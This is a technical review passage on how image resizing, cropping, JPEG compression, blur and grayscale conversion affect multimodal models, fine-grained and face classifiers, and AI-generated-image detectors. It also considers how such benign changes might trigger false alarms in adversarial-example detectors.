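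Cropping each picture by hand to the relevant part raised accuracy considerably when the answer took up a small or medium area of the picture, and less when it took up a large one. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* concludes that size itself causes the difficulty, but the crops also showed the models where to look, which may have helped most with the small answers.

In ordinary use, nobody tells the model where to look, and online services shrink large pictures before the model receives them. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a drone photograph of 8000 by 6000 pixels in which a car is 20 pixels wide. By the time the picture reaches one of Anthropic's Claude models, the car is about 6 pixels wide.

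To measure how much detail such shrinking removes, researchers printed five-character codes in ten sizes on plain gray backgrounds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half the codes when the capital letters were 4.2 pixels tall on a background 1024 pixels wide, but the letters had to be 12.0 pixels tall on a background 8000 pixels wide. The researchers also compared two size limits for Claude, the newer of which keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side on the largest background. If shrinking alone determines what a model can read, the smallest readable letters should differ by the same factor. The measured factors were 1.78 for Sonnet and 1.73 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

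Shrinking did not always fully explain the results. On a background 4096 pixels wide, the shrinking factor was only about 1.55 for both models. Qwen3.8-27B received the three smaller backgrounds at full size, yet the letter size it needed still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. A small detail in a large picture can apparently be hard to read even when the model receives every pixel.

Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. They sent each photograph whole or as an overview with up to nine enlarged tiles. A third method, the two-step zoom, first asked the model which region was needed and then sent that region at full detail. The table gives accuracy in percent.

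| Model | Whole photograph | Highest resolution setting | Tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | – | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | – | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 71.7 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | – | 83.7 | 82.2 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's first score was low mostly because OpenAI's default setting rejects very large pictures. The model scored 79.0% on the photographs it accepted. Zooming in recovered 9 to 15 points for the other four models, while Gemini's highest resolution setting added only about 4 to 6.

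Undoing the shrinkage can't explain the whole gain from tiles, because tiles also raised accuracy on the 304 photographs that Claude received at full size, by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the photographs that Claude shrinks, the gains were about 17 points for both. Vohra and Xu believe that tiles also help because the object fills more of each image. This would fit the ObjectNet result, where cropping helped although the classifiers' input size stayed the same.

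Cropping can also remove context the answer depends on. In an example from *Visual Funnel* (2025), a model that sees only a tight crop mistakes a parking space for a traffic lane. In another, a crop around seated diners leaves out a person standing nearby. *Visual Funnel* proposes sending the model crops at several scales, so that it receives both the detail and its surroundings.

Low confidence sometimes reveals that a detail is missing, depending on the model. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph. Claude and Gemini each replied that they could not tell in about half of these cases. Most of Claude's remaining answers came with low confidence, so only 5% to 9% of its cases were confident mistakes, compared with 43% to 48% for Gemini. The models stated these confidences in words, which may behave differently from softmax outputs.

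### Bird species and other fine distinctions

A large object can have the same problem if its class depends on a small feature. A bird may fill half the frame and still differ from a related species only by a thin ring around the eye.

In *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision*, Zheng, Salamah and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on CUB-200, a collection of photos of 200 bird species, and on general ImageNet classes. They resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before compressing it. They measured compression in bits per pixel, the file size in bits divided by the number of pixels. An uncompressed colour image has 24 bits per pixel. The table gives their results with standard JPEG rounding tables.

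| Images | Network | Accuracy at 8.7 to 10.1 bits per pixel (%) | Accuracy after stronger compression (%) | Bits per pixel after stronger compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | ResNet-18 | 55.2 | 34.9 | 0.22 |
| Bird species | MobileNetV2 | 63.4 | 40.9 | 0.25 |
| Bird species | MNasNet | 65.8 | 41.0 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 2.02 |
| ImageNet | MNasNet | 73.4 | 71.2 | 1.93 |
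| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-tiny | 82.1 | 78.2 | 1.86 |
| ImageNet | Swin-T | 81.1 | 75.6 | 1.99 |

Losses were much larger for bird species, at 20 to 25 points compared with 2 to 6, but the compressed bird pictures had only about an eighth as many bits per pixel. At 0.25 bits per pixel, a 224-by-224-pixel picture takes up about 1.6 kilobytes. Much of the difference may therefore come from the amount of compression, so the comparison does not show that classifiers lose fine distinctions sooner.

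Another result from the same experiments points slightly the other way. Zheng and colleagues trained new rounding tables to suit the classifiers. With these tables, MNasNet needed 1.75 bits per pixel on the bird pictures and 4.07 on ImageNet to match its accuracy under very light JPEG compression. MobileNetV2 needed 2.62 and 5.15. Many bird photographs have plain backgrounds such as sky or water, which take few bits to store, so the lower figures for birds do not prove that the species are easy to tell apart. A fair test would use the same photographs at the same JPEG quality for both tasks, asking the classifier first for "bird" and then for the species.

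The trained tables round fine patterns less and coarse patterns more than the standard tables do at the same file size, which is some indication that the bird classifiers use fine detail. Tables trained on ImageNet also beat standard JPEG on the birds, so the two tasks seem to depend on some of the same detail.

An example from Gandor and Nalepa shows how compression can make related classes harder to tell apart. In a photograph of two bears, the program located both animals at JPEG quality 20, but its labels for them included teddy bear, dog, elephant and sheep. It named one bear correctly at quality 25 and both at 30.

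*Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* reports that deep networks classifying microscope images of tissue stayed within 3% of their original accuracy only until the files had shrunk by just under 97%. It notes that an earlier cancer classifier still worked on files that were 99.6% smaller. The paper calls this difference marginal, but relative to the originals, the deep networks needed files more than seven times as large to stay within that 3% limit. It suggests that the earlier classifier relied on large-scale features, such as the size and position of the openings in glands, which survive even when compression destroys the texture. The two results come from separate studies, so other differences between them could also have contributed.

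### Faces under blur and compression

Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017) found in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition* that compression mostly did not make faces hard to tell apart, even though all faces have the same basic layout. They trained four networks on about 1.8 million photographs of faces, then tested them on 6,000 pairs, half of which showed the same person twice. For each pair, the program computed a list of numbers from each face and judged the faces to be the same person's if the lists were similar enough. The researchers altered only one photograph in each pair.

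JPEG compression hardly affected any of the networks until the quality reached its lowest setting, where every 8 by 8 block becomes a single colour. This amounts to shrinking the picture to an eighth of its width and height. Blur lowered accuracy quickly. The lowest JPEG setting lowered accuracy about as much as a blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. In Dodge and Karam's tests, object classifiers also tolerated JPEG much better than blur.

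A fine distinction can therefore survive strong compression, at least when the object fills most of the image, as these faces did. The task was also fairly easy, because a program that compares two people picked from a large collection can often rely on hair, age or face shape. Telling sisters apart, or finding one person among a million, should require finer detail, and these results do not show how compression affects those tasks.

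### Classes that differ in colour

In the same study, converting one or both photographs of a pair to grayscale reduced accuracy only marginally for three of the four networks. AlexNet's accuracy fell more, as it did in the grayscale tests by Geirhos and colleagues. Grm and colleagues infer that the networks, which had trained only on colour photographs, make little use of colour.

That works for faces because their shapes and shading differ. A classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones has fewer cues besides color. With the usual weights, a red of (200, 40, 30) has a luma of 59.8 + 23.5 + 3.4, or about 87. A green of (60, 115, 30) has a luma of 17.9 + 67.5 + 3.4, or about 89. A person can hardly see a difference of two levels, and ordinary variations in lighting would hide it. If the tomatoes have the same shape and surface, grayscale conversion removes almost all the information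 that distinguishes ripe from unripe.

The average loss of accuracy over 16 broad categories, such as cat and truck, doesn't show how many classes are like this. If one class in 50 became unrecognisable in gray and the others were unaffected, average accuracy would fall by at most two percentage points, and only per-class results would reveal the failure.

### Classifiers of AI-generated images

Programs that tell AI-generated images from photographs often depend on faint regularities, invisible to people, that image generators leave in how neighbouring pixels vary together. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) report in *RAID* that earlier studies found "drastic effects" on such programs from ordinary resizing and compression. For their own tests, they cropped the images instead of shrinking them, because cropping preserves the relations between neighbouring pixels that shrinking would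 smooth.

Cropping is usually riskier than slight shrinking for an ordinary classifier, because a crop can cut off part of the object while slight shrinking is mostly harmless. The reverse is true for a program that looks for pixel-level traces, since slight shrinking may remove the traces and a small crop keeps them.

Eddoubi and colleagues also tested several published programs on unattacked images. The AI-generated images in their collection had the same file format and compression strength as the matching photographs. Two of the programs had AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Retraining them on images from the same collection raised the figures to 0.84 and 0.99. The researchers suspect that the images and their processing differed too much from the programs' original training data. The comparison does not separate the effect of compression from that of unfamiliar image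 generators.

Matching the compression also prevents a shortcut. If all the photographs in a training set are JPEG files and all the AI-generated images are uncompressed, a program can reach high accuracy by detecting JPEG blocks. It would then label any compressed picture a photograph.

Some detectors of AI-generated images need no training. They use part of an image generator to encode and rebuild an image, then measure how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. A small difference suggests that the image came from that generator. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* explains that the finest detail affects this difference most. One detector it tests therefore repeats the measurement on a slightly blurred copy and subtracts the second difference from the first. Smoothing a real photograph should make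 it easier to rebuild, and so more likely to be classified as AI-generated, though JPEG blocks may have the opposite effect.

### Why these images could cause false alarms

The classifier's output for a benign image in any of these groups could shift as much as it does for an adversarial example. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a bird the probabilities 0.80 for the correct species, 0.15 for a similar one and 0.05 for everything else. Smoothing removes the ring around the eye, and the probabilities become 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10. The L1 distance between the two outputs is 0.65 + 0.60 + 0.05, or 1.30. The best ImageNet detector that Xu and colleagues tested had a threshold of 1.21, so it would flag this picture as an attack.

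The claim that small objects cause more false alarms is an inference, because Xu, Bahat, Liu and their colleagues give false alarm rates for whole collections of images, not by object size. The closest evidence comes from Steinhauser and colleagues, whose object-detection program changed its output most for small objects. Azulay and Weiss also found that labels changed more often when a photograph took up less of the frame.

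The multimodal tests give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. For each of the four Claude and Gemini models, switching from the whole photograph to tiles corrected at least 75 of the 601 answers and made at least 8 correct answers wrong. A check that flagged every such change would have raised false alarms on at least 14% of the questions, since none of the pictures had been attacked. Tiles are a bigger change than the transformations that detectors use, and some answers would have changed if the same request had been repeated, so this figure is not an estimate of any real detector's false alarm rate.

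The effect could also be weaker. If the classifier bases its label on the background or a larger object, losing the small object changes little. If it was already unsure, its probabilities may be spread over many classes and so change less. But classifiers probably mislabel small objects more often, and Bahat and colleagues found that predictions shift more for benign images that are misclassified than for those classified correctly.

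An average false alarm rate can hide a high rate on images of small objects. Suppose 10% of a service's benign images show small objects, and the detector flags 30% of those but only 2.2% of the others. The overall rate is about 5%, which looks acceptable. If the share of small objects later rises to 40%, the overall rate rises to 13.3%. For a service that handles only drone photographs, it would be 30%.

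A higher threshold for small objects would reduce these alarms, but an attacker could exploit it by starting from a picture of a small object. Running the check on a crop around the object might work better, since the object would fill more of the image and its label should change less. But the service would first have to find the object, which is harder after compression.

Researchers could test the link without collecting new data, because ImageNet already has boxes around the objects in its validation photographs. They could sort an existing detector's false alarms by box area.
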